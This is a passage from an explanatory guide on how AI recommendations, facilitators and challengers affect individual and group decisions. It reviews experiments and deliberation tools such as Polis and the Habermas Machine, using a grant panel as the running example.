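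The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group had no AI. A second got a yes-or-no recommendation, a third got the recommendation with an explanation and signs of its uncertainty, and a fourth got the recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation. The AI's output came from GPT-4, and the researchers set its accuracy at 70%.

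Overall accuracy didn't differ reliably among the five groups, but their thresholds did. Without AI, the threshold was about 1.16, on a scale where zero means no leaning towards yes or no and higher numbers mean people demand more evidence.

| What people saw | Threshold compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| Recommendation with explanation | 0.34 lower |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring | 0.21 lower |
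| Evidence without a recommendation | 0.09 lower, which could be chance |

All three designs with a recommendation made people readier to say yes, and the one with an explanation had the largest effect. Adding tools for exploring alternatives didn't undo this effect. The threshold for saying yes also fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten in the groups with a plain or explained recommendation, but it didn't fall reliably in the group with evidence alone or the group without AI.

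People took the longest when they saw only the evidence, at 48.5 seconds a puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds when they saw only the recommendation. That is 68% more time for about the same accuracy. If the ratio held for the panel, the five hours each member spends on the ten finalists would become more than eight.

The experiment shows that recommendations lowered the threshold, but it doesn't clearly show that evidence alone lowered it less. The drop with evidence alone was about half the drop with a bare recommendation, but the difference, 0.10, is less than twice the standard error of either estimate. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task shifted just as much. But all the participants were lay people, so this is weak evidence of how a radiologist or an experienced grant-maker would respond.

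Miller proposed evaluative AI and helped run both this experiment and the one with Le, which makes his report of no gain in accuracy here more credible. It would still be useful for researchers with no stake in the idea to repeat both experiments.

### When a lower threshold is a fault

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, thinking of a forensic analyst who might accuse the wrong person. But people without AI were already reluctant to say yes. In a word puzzle, a wrong yes is no worse than a wrong no, so moving people closer to having no bias either way isn't obviously bad.

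Whether it is bad depends on what each kind of error costs. If people want to keep the expected cost of mistakes down, they should say yes when the probability that yes is correct exceeds

cost of a wrong yes / (cost of a wrong yes + cost of a wrong no).

If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, the panel should say yes when it is more than 50% sure that yes is right. When the panel is choosing finalists, wrongly including an application wastes some reading time, but wrongly excluding one may lose the best project for good. If the panel considers the wrong exclusion four times as bad, it should include any application with more than a 20% chance of deserving a place. If it is deciding whether to report an applicant for fraud, and considers a false accusation nine times as bad as a missed fraud, it should wait until it is 90% sure.

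An interface that makes people more willing to say yes could therefore improve the shortlist but do serious harm in the fraud check. The problem is that its users don't know it has influenced them. If a panel wants to be more generous when shortlisting, it can write that into its rules, where members can debate it.

### Opposing cases

In court, two sides argue before someone who has to choose between them. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes a planned test of this approach with medical students and doctors. In one format, a single system presents two possible diagnoses with an argument for each. In the other, two systems present arguments for rival diagnoses. Participants will first diagnose five cases with an ordinary recommendation, then five with one of these two formats.

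The 2025 paper describes the study's design but has no results, so we don't yet know whether this helps. Because everyone gets the ordinary format first, practice could make the opposing format look better than it is. The researchers will measure accuracy and confidence, and will ask people how far they felt steered, whether the decision felt like their own and whether they felt responsible for it.

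For the panel, a well-written page on each side could make a strong application and a weak one look equally good. Two pages about the library and the charity also encourage a member to pick one of them, although the panel may have a better use for the money. Mishra and colleagues cite a study by Reingold and colleagues in which adding reasons to a disagreement could increase overreliance compared with a simple signal that two models disagreed. A panel that tries opposing cases should at least require a page reference to the application for each claim, so that members can check it quickly.

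### Feedback on people's own reasons

Reicherts and colleagues built ExtendAI, an assistant that comments on people's plans after they explain them. They had 21 people, most of them experienced investors, manage an imaginary portfolio chosen from 31 funds. At one stage, participants wrote their planned trades and reasons, and GPT-4o inserted comments in bold into their text, pointing out risks and gaps. At another stage, the AI recommended funds to add or remove. The order of these stages varied from person to person.

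| | Feedback on own plan | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds people looked at | 20 | 13 |
| Confident in the decision | 14 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 14 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Said the AI gave new insights | 11 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

With feedback, 23% of the trades participants made weren't in their original plan, so they did change their minds. With recommendations, 45% of their trades came straight from the AI's list. Their portfolios became slightly more diversified across countries with feedback, but the difference was small compared with the variation among participants. Participants were split about evenly on which design they preferred.

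These results describe 21 people, many of whom the researchers recruited through their own networks, and satisfaction depended partly on invented market prices. The follow-up paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), adds that people seemed to feel more ownership of their decisions with feedback and tended to blame the AI for poor results when it had made recommendations. It also warns that an early recommendation may anchor people's thinking, though it can help them get started.

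On the grant screen, a member might write that she would fund the library because nobody else nearby offers evening classes and the building is already there. The AI could add that the application lists no tutor and that its heating budget covers only daytime opening. She can check both comments in a minute, and they concern the reasons she gave. But she won't learn from feedback on the library that she has overlooked an excellent choir, so she should read the other finalists' applications before writing her case.

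### Point-by-point dialogue

With an ordinary recommendation, someone who agrees with half of the AI's reasoning still has to accept or reject the whole answer. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets people discuss each part of the reasoning. The person and the AI each assess how much every aspect of a case should raise or lower the overall estimate, and explain why. They then discuss the aspects where they differ, and either can revise its assessment. A prediction model trained for the task supplies the AI's estimates, and a language model handles the conversation.

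Ma and colleagues tested this on graduate admissions, asking people who had been admitted to a graduate programme to predict applicants' chances of an offer. Those who used the dialogue predicted more accurately than those who got an ordinary explained recommendation, and were better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. The study was exploratory, and the researchers deliberately chose hard cases on which people and the AI were each right only about half the time. They think the dialogue may be unnecessary when either the person or the AI is already very good at the task.

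For the library, the member and the AI might agree about need but disagree about track record. She could point out that the library has run a weekly children's group for six years, which the AI had not counted as experience. That would give the AI a reason to raise its rating. If the AI raised it just because she kept saying she likes libraries, the rating would only reflect her own opinion. The panel can guard against this by requiring the AI to cite a new fact whenever it changes a rating.

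### Several AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. People answered, read the AIs' answers and reasons one after another, and then answered again.

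Three AIs produced better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The reoffending task showed no reliable difference, and five AIs did no better than three on any task.

Agreement among the AIs had a large effect on people's answers. In the income task with three AIs, people who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three AIs gave it, compared with 46% when only two did. But people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when two were wrong.

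Conformity still helped overall, because the AIs were usually right when they all agreed. In panels of five, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer in the reoffending and dating tasks. A three-to-two split lowered people's confidence on some tasks and didn't improve their accuracy on any. In a second study, with 88 more people, giving the three AI advisers human faces, names and a chatty tone made no reliable difference to accuracy.

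Agreement among AIs is stronger evidence when their mistakes are independent. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%. So when they agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 93% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time. Agreement looks the same on the screen in both cases, and anyone can produce a majority by running the same model more than once.

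The foundation can use its past attendance figures to check whether unanimous forecasts were more accurate. It can't do that for the awards. There, three AIs that all favour the charity have only given the panel three sets of reasons to examine, and some of those reasons may be the same but worded differently.

### Choosing a format

Designers should first settle whether a person can check the machine's answer faster than she could work it out. If she can, the interface should show the answer with the exact evidence for it, whatever the stakes. For a budget error, the evidence is the page, the line and the sum.

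A bare recommendation from a machine with a good record is usually enough when checking is slow and each decision matters little, or when there are too many decisions to examine closely. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions at scale. Adding a persuasive paragraph to each recommendation would mainly make people more likely to accept it, so the time is better spent checking a random sample thoroughly.

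When checking is slow, the stakes are high and people have time, they should see evidence for and against several options before any verdict. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), which presents a clinical case study, argues that the extra effort can be worthwhile in medium- and high-stakes work under those conditions. The panel could use this format for its ten finalists, ask members to write down their reasons and then offer feedback on those reasons. Dialogue makes sense for the few applications where a member and the AI still disagree and neither has a clearly better record.

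The remaining decisions are high-stakes and slow to check, and there is no time to check them. No screen layout will make a panel deliberate over ten finalists in 20 minutes. The panel can postpone the awards, or discuss fewer applications and tell the remaining applicants that it didn't consider them fully.

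## Running a small-group decision with an AI

The panel has set aside an afternoon for its ten finalists, and each member has already read and privately scored the applications. Together the five members know more than any one of them. One has visited the library, another has heard that the charity's manager is leaving, and a third used to run evening classes. The meeting is worth holding only if members share those facts and take them into account when making the awards, and groups often fail at both.

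### How groups go wrong

Groups spend much of their time discussing facts that everyone already knows. All five members have read that the library has never run a class, so any of them may bring it up, but only one knows about the manager. If she doesn't mention it, or mentions it while the others are looking for the right page, the panel decides without it. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are also more likely to share facts that favour the option they already prefer.

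Status makes this worse. A new member may agree with the chair aloud while privately disagreeing, especially if the chair decides whether she stays on the panel. Even among equals, someone who disagrees with four others tends to go along with them. Groups also settle early. Two members praise the charity in the first five minutes, a third agrees, and the panel spends the rest of the hour justifying a choice it has already made.

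Psychologists study these failures with hidden profiles, group tasks in which members can find the best option only if they share facts that each holds alone. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used one in which three people choose among three candidates for a professor's job. Each candidate has ten ratings, and the best candidate is the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members see the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member also sees two that nobody else sees.

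| "Exceptional" ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three, if they share everything | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite. Candidate A is the right choice, but member 1 can't prove it without the others' facts.

An AI's ranking could add to the problem, because it is one more thing that everyone in the room can see. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals used an AI to help predict whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, according to a summary in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Groups also gave the AI more of the credit for correct decisions.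 Their decisions were fairer by one measure, which compares accuracy across different kinds of defendant, and relying more on an AI helps when the AI is right. But this early evidence is a reason not to assume that five people will check a ranking more carefully than one.

### The nominal group technique and the Delphi method

People were trying to fix meetings long before they had AI. The nominal group technique, which management researchers developed around 1970, has people work alone for part of a meeting. For the grant panel, it would go like this:

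1. The chair asks one question, such as "What do we know about each finalist that matters?"
2. Members write down their answers in silence.
3. Each member in turn reads out one item, and the chair adds it to a shared list. Nobody comments yet. The rounds continue until nobody has anything new.
4. The panel goes through the list to clarify items and merge duplicates.
5. Members score or rank the finalists privately, and the chair adds up the results.

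The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s for forecasting, keeps people apart the whole time.

1. A coordinator sends the same question to each expert.
2. The experts answer separately and give reasons.
3. The coordinator sends everyone the middle answer, the spread and the reasons, without names.
4. The experts answer again, and those who are still far from the middle explain why.
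5. The coordinator repeats this until the answers stop changing much, then reports the final spread.

The two methods address the same failures in different ways:

| Failure | Nominal group technique | Delphi method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating shared facts | Members take turns adding something new | Everyone receives everyone's reasons |
| Deferring to status | Everyone gets a turn, and the vote is private | Nobody knows who gave which answer |
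| Conforming | Members write before they talk | Every answer is private |
| Settling early | Members finish the list before they judge it | Each round reopens the question |

In Delphi, the middle answer can act as an anchor. Suppose the members score the library 60, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The member who gave it 60 may have noticed that it has no tutor. If she moves to 75 after seeing that the middle score is 80, the panel looks more united but has learned nothing about the missing tutor. Delphi also takes days. A panel that meets in one room can use the nominal group technique instead and ask for private answers more than once, as in Delphi.

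### Four roles for the AI

An AI can join a meeting in several roles, and each carries a different risk.

| Role | What the AI does in the grant meeting | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | Scores and ranks the finalists | Members defer to it |
| Facilitator | Keeps the list of facts and invites quiet members to speak | It steers the panel through what it leaves out |
| Challenger | Argues against the leading applications | Members ignore it |
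| Member | Gives opinions and has a vote | Nobody can answer for its vote |

A facilitator guides a group's discussion without choosing for it. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (Jannach, Delić and colleagues, 2025) argues that this role suits groups better than advice alone. Researchers have worked for more than 25 years on systems that combine people's preferences into one group recommendation, but Jannach and colleagues find few in real use. They suggest that members should mostly talk to one another, while the AI summarises, watches for people who haven't spoken and helps with conflicts. The paper is an essay proposing a research programme, so it doesn't show that this works.

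The case for making the AI a member of the group is weaker. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Zheng and colleagues in which an AI with nominally equal standing stayed on the edge of the discussion because it handled social nuances poorly. Córdova and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with professionals developing product ideas. An AI "teammate" helped individuals perform about as well as teams, but teams with the AI did not do significantly better than teams without it. A grant panel has a further reason to refuse the AI a vote, because the chair couldn't give applicants a reason for an award decided by that vote.

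The same AI shouldn't both rank the applications and facilitate the meeting. If it has already put the charity first, its summaries may dwell on the charity's strengths, and members would find this hard to notice. The panel can run the facilitator as a separate program with no access to the scores. Nobody seems to have tested this precaution directly, but the two main experiments on AI facilitators used programs that weren't given the right answer.

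### A facilitator that didn't know the answer

Córdova and colleagues gave their hiring task to 414 people in 138 groups of three. The members were strangers who talked by text chat. A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, an AI facilitator sent messages to the whole group. In the rest, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages only that member could see.

The facilitators could send three kinds of message: a summary of the discussion so far, a prompt to someone who had contributed little, or an argument for a rival to the candidate the group was settling on. They could see the chat but not the candidates' ratings.

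After each new message from a participant, GPT-5 scored how much each kind of message would help at that moment, from 0 to 100. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote that kind of message. Otherwise, it stayed silent. For example, if a summary scored 55, a prompt 78 and a challenge 40, the facilitator would prompt the quiet member. If somebody posted while it was writing, the system discarded its message and started again.

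The model's instructions listed what should raise or lower each score. Repetition, or several topics at once, raised the score for a summary. A member's silence over the last eight to ten lines raised the score for a prompt, and quick agreement with no objections raised the score for a challenge. A similar message within the last five lines lowered the score, to keep the facilitator from nagging. The scoring guide defined 60 to 70 as a "moderate need" and 80 to 100 as a "strong need", so with a threshold of 70, the facilitator spoke only when the model rated the need as more than moderate. Córdova and colleagues chose the threshold partly from pilot conversations and say it needs better validation.

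A group succeeded if all three members privately voted for candidate A after the discussion. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) succeeded. With a shared facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and the result with private facilitators was the same. The 24-point improvement has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The tie between the two kinds of facilitator is even less certain, because with so few groups either could be 20 points better.

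People preferred the shared facilitator, rating it higher on all eight questions about its usefulness, and seven of the differences were statistically reliable. Some people with private facilitators disliked that their colleagues were getting different messages. Members of a grant panel would have the same complaint, probably more strongly, because they have to trust one another next year as well.

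### Sharing facts or just agreeing

Getting people to share what they knew doesn't seem to fully explain why the facilitators improved groups' choices. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about candidate A, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators chose correctly just as often as those with a shared one, but mentioned only 1.9, which wasn't reliably different from 1.7.

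Another possibility is that the facilitators helped groups to agree. Both kinds led to about 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice, and to more unanimous votes. Members had a reason to want unanimity, because each earned a $1.50 bonus on top of a basic payment of $2.80 if all three chose the right candidate. One member of every group started out favouring candidate A. If groups settled on one member's first choice at random, they would be right a third of the time, so anything that made them agree more often would also make them right more often.

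Córdova and colleagues report how many members of each group had seen enough facts by the end to put candidate A ahead. Dividing the groups by that number gives some support to this second explanation.

| Members with enough facts to choose A | Correct without a facilitator | Correct with either facilitator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 9 of 15 (60%) | 23 of 31 (74%) |
| Fewer than three | 6 of 31 (19%) | 29 of 61 (48%) |

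The facilitators made a bigger difference in groups where at least one member lacked the facts to justify the choice. In 11 facilitated groups, nobody had enough facts to prefer A, yet six of those groups chose A unanimously. These comparisons are exploratory and the numbers are small. A more favourable reading is that a member without all the facts was sensibly persuaded by someone who had them. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private facilitators may have helped people take unwelcome information seriously.

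For the grant panel, though, more agreement could be a bad result. If three members like the charity and two are wavering, a facilitator that speeds up consensus may end the discussion before anyone mentions the manager. The grant decision doesn't require unanimity, and the chair shouldn't ask for it.

The facilitators also had two advantages that they would lack in a grant meeting. The shared facilitator's instructions listed which member had information on which criteria, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. Its summary template also counted each candidate's "exceptional" ratings, and that count determined the right answer. A grant panel can recreate the first advantage by having members list beforehand what they know about, such as adult education or the north side of town. But counting good points can't settle whether evening classes are worth more than a choir,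 so the panel would still lack the second advantage.

### A larger experiment with no improvement

Alsobay and colleagues found that an AI facilitator could get groups to share more facts without improving their decisions. They had 281 groups of five people choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Each group had either no facilitator, a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, a human facilitator without special training, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

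Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no facilitator. Everyone contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with the AI, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. The AI also singled out quiet members more readily than human facilitators did, addressing someone directly in 68% of its messages compared with 25% of theirs. Some participants found this helpful, and others felt pressured.

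None of it led to better choices. Groups chose the best city 31% of the time with no facilitator, 30% with a human facilitator and 23% with the AI, and the differences could be due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues scored each fact as a point for or against a city. By that measure, 63% of the groups with the AI had mentioned enough facts for the best city to come out ahead, but most of those groups still chose another city. They may have weighed some facts differently from the researchers, but the larger problem seems to be that facts about the early favourite influenced them more than facts about its rivals.

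The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, a facilitator that chose when to intervene, and a rule that told participants exactly how to pick the winner. Their facilitator could also argue against the favourite, while the one in the larger experiment only elicited and organised facts. The AI's messages in the larger experiment averaged 79 words, against nine for the human facilitators, and took up much of a ten-minute chat.

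In the hiring task, the three members began with three different favourites, so they had something to argue about. In the city task, the researchers arranged the facts so that all five members began with the same wrong favourite. A panel that sees the AI's ranking before it talks may end up like the city group, with all five members starting from the same charity. That is a good reason to hide the ranking until members have shared their facts, although neither experiment tested this.

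### Challengers and unequal power

Bringing in a challenger is one way to stop a group from settling early. Traditionally this is a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the group whatever their own view. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that assigned advocates stimulated less thought than people who sincerely disagreed. When everyone knows that an objection is part of a role, they don't have to wonder whether a colleague has seen something they missed. The advocate can also lose some of the group's goodwill.

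An AI challenger has no goodwill to lose, but its objections are even less sincere. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee and colleagues proposed using the AI to pass on real dissent. A member who was afraid to disagree could send her objection privately to the AI, which would reword it and post it as its own. To protect her, the AI would also post objections it generated itself, so that nobody could tell which objections came from a member.

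*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured the safe option and the junior's favoured a bold one, and the junior believed that the seniors would decide whether she got a bonus. Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted only its own counterarguments, while in the rest it also passed on the junior's objections. Juniors rated the experience from 1 to 7.

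| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay had the opposite of its intended effect, and interviews suggest why. Seniors found the AI easy to dismiss, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When they ignored an objection a junior had sent through it, she felt worse than if she had kept quiet. Juniors also had to write to the AI while following the conversation, then wait for its next turn, which came only once every eight messages. When the AI posted its own objections instead, juniors lost nothing if the seniors ignored it, and some felt less alone.

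These results rest on just 12 juniors for each kind of AI, all of them Korean, and deference to seniors may be unusually strong in Korea. Two papers report the counterargument result, but their data probably come from the same 12 groups. The earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, found that AI counterarguments raised juniors' satisfaction in 12 groups. Juniors' average rating of how safe they felt with the AI is 4.08 in both papers, with the same spread. The ratings without AI differ, as they would if the larger paper averaged them over all 24 groups.

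The juniors were more satisfied with the AI's counterarguments but not much more powerful. About 80% of the decisions in the larger study followed the seniors' preference. That doesn't prove that the seniors bullied anyone, since three people will usually outvote one. The tasks had no right answer, so the study can't show whether challenges led to better decisions. The only favourable evidence on accuracy comes from Córdova and colleagues, who combined challenges with summaries and prompts.

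An AI challenger is worth having as a backup when nobody sincerely disagrees. If a member does disagree, the panel should hear from her directly, provided she is willing. A member who isn't willing needs protection that relaying her objection doesn't give her, such as a private ballot in which her vote counts as much as the chair's. She is safer still if the chair has no say over her place on the panel.

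### A timed protocol for the panel

The following meeting takes two and a quarter hours. Members have read the ten finalists and scored them privately beforehand.

| Step | Minutes | What happens | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First private ballot | 10 | Each member checks her scores and picks three finalists. Nobody sees the totals | Mixed results with individuals; inferred for groups |
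| Pooling of facts | 30 | For each finalist, members take turns adding facts to a shared list | AI prompts brought out more facts in one large experiment |
| Discussion | 45 | Members compare finalists, with an AI facilitator that can't see any scores | Better decisions in one experiment, not in another |
| AI ranking revealed | 10 | Members see the AI's ranking and its scores for each criterion | Inferred |
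| Challenge | 20 | A member or the AI argues against the leading applications, and the panel answers | AI challenges raised satisfaction; effect on accuracy not tested separately |
| Second private ballot | 5 | Each member picks three again, and the three applications with the most votes win | Used in experiments, but not compared with open voting |
| Recorded reasons | 15 | The panel writes down its reasons and any remaining objections | Inferred |

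Nobody has tested the whole sequence. Its order is based on the reasoning that members should each commit to a view before they hear one another's, and share facts before the AI gives them all the same favourite.

Three minutes per finalist in the second step gives each member about half a minute. The newest member should speak first and the chair last, so that nobody has to contradict the chair to add a fact. Members should also say where a fact comes from, so that the group can check a rumor such as "I heard the manager is leaving" by phone before denying the charity a grant because of it.

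The panel can't and shouldn't give all ten finalists equal discussion time. Software can put the finalists with the largest gaps between scores, such as the library, at the top of the agenda without showing anyone the scores. The facilitator's messages should be short and visible to everyone. They should summarise facts without counting them, because a tally of good points would in effect be another ranking.

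When the AI's ranking appears, members should first look for facts behind it that aren't on their list. For example, it is useful to learn that the AI marked the library down for having no tutor if nobody had noticed this. If the AI marked it down for inexperience that the panel has already discussed, members learn only that the AI gives inexperience more weight than they do. A panel that wants to know how far the ranking moves people can take an extra ballot just before revealing it.

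During the challenge, the chair can ask whether anyone still prefers an application that is losing. If nobody speaks up, the AI argues against each of the three leading applications. It should also challenge its own ranking. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which a conversational agent criticised AI output effectively but struggled against a group's prevailing opinion. Because people find an AI's objections easy to ignore, Lee and colleagues suggest asking for a short reply to each one before the group closes the decision. The suggestion is sensible, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit when they made individuals write replies to warnings.

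The second ballot should stay private even if everyone seems to agree, since that is when a doubtful member most needs privacy. If applications tie for the last grant, the panel discusses only those and votes again. A three-to-two result is a valid decision, and the panel should record it as one.

*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) offers a useful format for that record. The software marks each objection as open, answered, accepted as a remaining concern, rejected with a reason, or deferred by a person. A minority report gives the evidence for an objection and what would have to change for the objection to alter the recommendation. Manivannan tested the software only on invented cases, with no human participants, so the format is a suggestion about what to write down. For the library, the entry might read: "Funded, three votes to two. Nobody else offers evening classes within 14 miles. Two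 members object that there is no tutor, and would have supported the grant if the library had named one."

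## Deliberation among hundreds or thousands of people

Five people can hear one another out in an afternoon. But if the foundation also wanted to ask 2,000 residents what it should pay for next year, a meeting where each spoke for a minute would last more than 33 hours. Finding the time wouldn't solve the problem, because, as *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (2016) points out, people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once and tend to disengage as a group grows.

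A large group therefore needs help selecting the statements each person reads, grouping similar opinions and summarising the result. Software can do all three, but at each step it takes over part of the group's choice. Suppose the residents write 400 statements and each person reads 40. A good proposal that the software rarely shows can't gather much support. If the software puts tenants and homeowners in one group, a proposal that most tenants hate can look popular with everybody. A summary such as "residents want something done about teenagers" might combine 50 people who want a youth club with 50 who want a curfew.

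### How Polis works

Polis is an open-source program that collects opinions from large groups. Its developers describe the method in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021).

1. An organiser asks an open question and usually adds a few statements to start things off.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's.
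3. The program records each vote as 1, −1 or 0. Where someone hasn't voted on a statement, it fills in the average vote, and it drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
4. It draws a map on which people who vote alike are close together. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces each person's votes to two coordinates.
5. It divides the people on the map into between two and five opinion groups.
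6. It lists the statements that set each group apart and those that all the groups tend to support.

The program uses only the votes, so it works in any language. The lack of replies also makes it harder to take the conversation off topic.

Nobody votes on everything, so Polis has to choose what to show next. It chooses partly at random, giving each statement a weight of

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]².

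Here *E* is larger for statements that help place people on the map, and *N* is the number of votes so far. The last factor starts at 9 for a new statement and falls towards 1, which makes new statements more likely to appear. After that, popularity matters a lot. Of two statements that are otherwise alike, one that 15 of its first 20 voters supported is about seven times as likely to appear next as one that five of 20 supported.

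This saves people from reading statements that hardly anyone likes. But if the foundation emails the sports clubs a week before it tells anyone else, the first 20 voters may all be footballers, and a proposal for evening classes could start badly for that reason alone.

### Agreement across groups

Polis ranks statements for common ground with a score that the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains. For each opinion group, the program estimates the chance that a member would agree:

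(agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2).

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and stop a handful of votes from pushing it close to 0 or 1.

Suppose the residents who vote form a group of 90 and a group of 10, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 90 | Agree in group of 10 | Agree overall | Score |
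| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for a night bus | 80 | 2 | 82% | 81/92 × 3/12 = 0.22 |
| Pay for evening classes | 60 | 7 | 67% | 61/92 × 8/12 = 0.44 |

A majority vote would put the night bus first, but the score puts evening classes first because both groups mostly support them. A small group united against a statement can keep it far down the list. That protects ten disabled residents from a majority that never thinks about them, but it would equally protect ten landlords from a proposal to inspect their flats. The organiser can't tell from the votes alone which case she has.

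The result also depends on how the program divides people into groups. If it treated all 100 people as one group, the night bus would score 0.81 and evening classes 0.67, reversing their order. The Project acknowledges in *Opinion Group* that there is no one "right way" to detect the groups. The foundation can try several groupings and trust the statements that stay near the top in all of them.

Missing votes can mislead too. If nobody in the small group had seen the night bus statement, that group's estimate would be 0.5, twice what it was after all ten had voted. The screen should therefore show each group's vote count next to the score.

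### What became of the Uber consultation

The best-known public use of Polis is vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic technologists set up for national policy questions. In 2015 it considered how to regulate Uber. According to Small and colleagues, close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed about half the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The final analysis covered 98 statements and the 1,238 people who had voted on at least seven.

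Those people split into a group for Uber and a group against it. The two dimensions of the map captured about 28% of the variation in their votes, so the map left out most of the detail in their opinions. Polis also showed that both groups wanted fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance, and that nearly everyone thought Uber's arrival was a chance to improve taxis. The wording of statements mattered a good deal. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they accepted that taxi services could improve.

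Small and colleagues say that Polis has directly affected legislation, but they built it, so the claim needs independent support. The rules for Uber in Taiwan changed repeatedly afterwards. In December 2016 the legislature sharply raised fines for unlicensed ride-sharing, as Fortune reported in *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020) describes a truce in early 2017 that let Uber operate through car rental firms. In 2019, under pressure from the taxi industry, the transport ministry ruled that rental services could charge only by the hour or day, so Uber had to work with taxi companies or leave.

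The government regulated Uber, as both groups wanted, but it might well have done so without asking anyone. The agreement on "fair regulation" also didn't settle how Uber could charge, which mattered far more to the companies than the general principle did.

In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026), an anthropologist at Leiden University, makes the more basic objection that Polis creates "illusions of consensus" by collecting votes on isolated statements of at most 140 characters. She reports that a Dutch civic association gave up on Polis after one experiment. Its leader saw no connection between the statements his group supposedly agreed on, and he thought people could reach consensus only by talking to one another.

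That is one group's experience, but the criticism seems right if anyone treats the list as a decision. Residents could agree with ten statements that together would cost five times the foundation's budget to act on. Small and colleagues describe the output more modestly, as a map to use in later stages of a process. They also warn that Polis isn't good at ranking approaches, so the foundation could use it to ask what the town lacks but not to choose three grants from 40.

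*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan discussion about governing AI that used the map in this way. Participants started with the five statements that had most divided people online. Their opinions became less polarised during the discussion, though the amount varied by statement. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether starting from Polis results helped more than discussion alone would have, but a map is a sensible way to choose a meeting's topics.

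### The Habermas Machine

Polis ranks statements that people have written, while the Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind, writes new ones that a whole group might endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

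| Step | What happens | Whose preferences count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About five people each write an opinion in private | Their own |
| 2 | A language model drafts 16 group statements | Nobody's yet |
| 3 | A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts | Predicted |
| 4 | A voting rule combines the predictions and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners | Predicted |
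| 5 | People rank the winners, and the same rule picks one | Their own |
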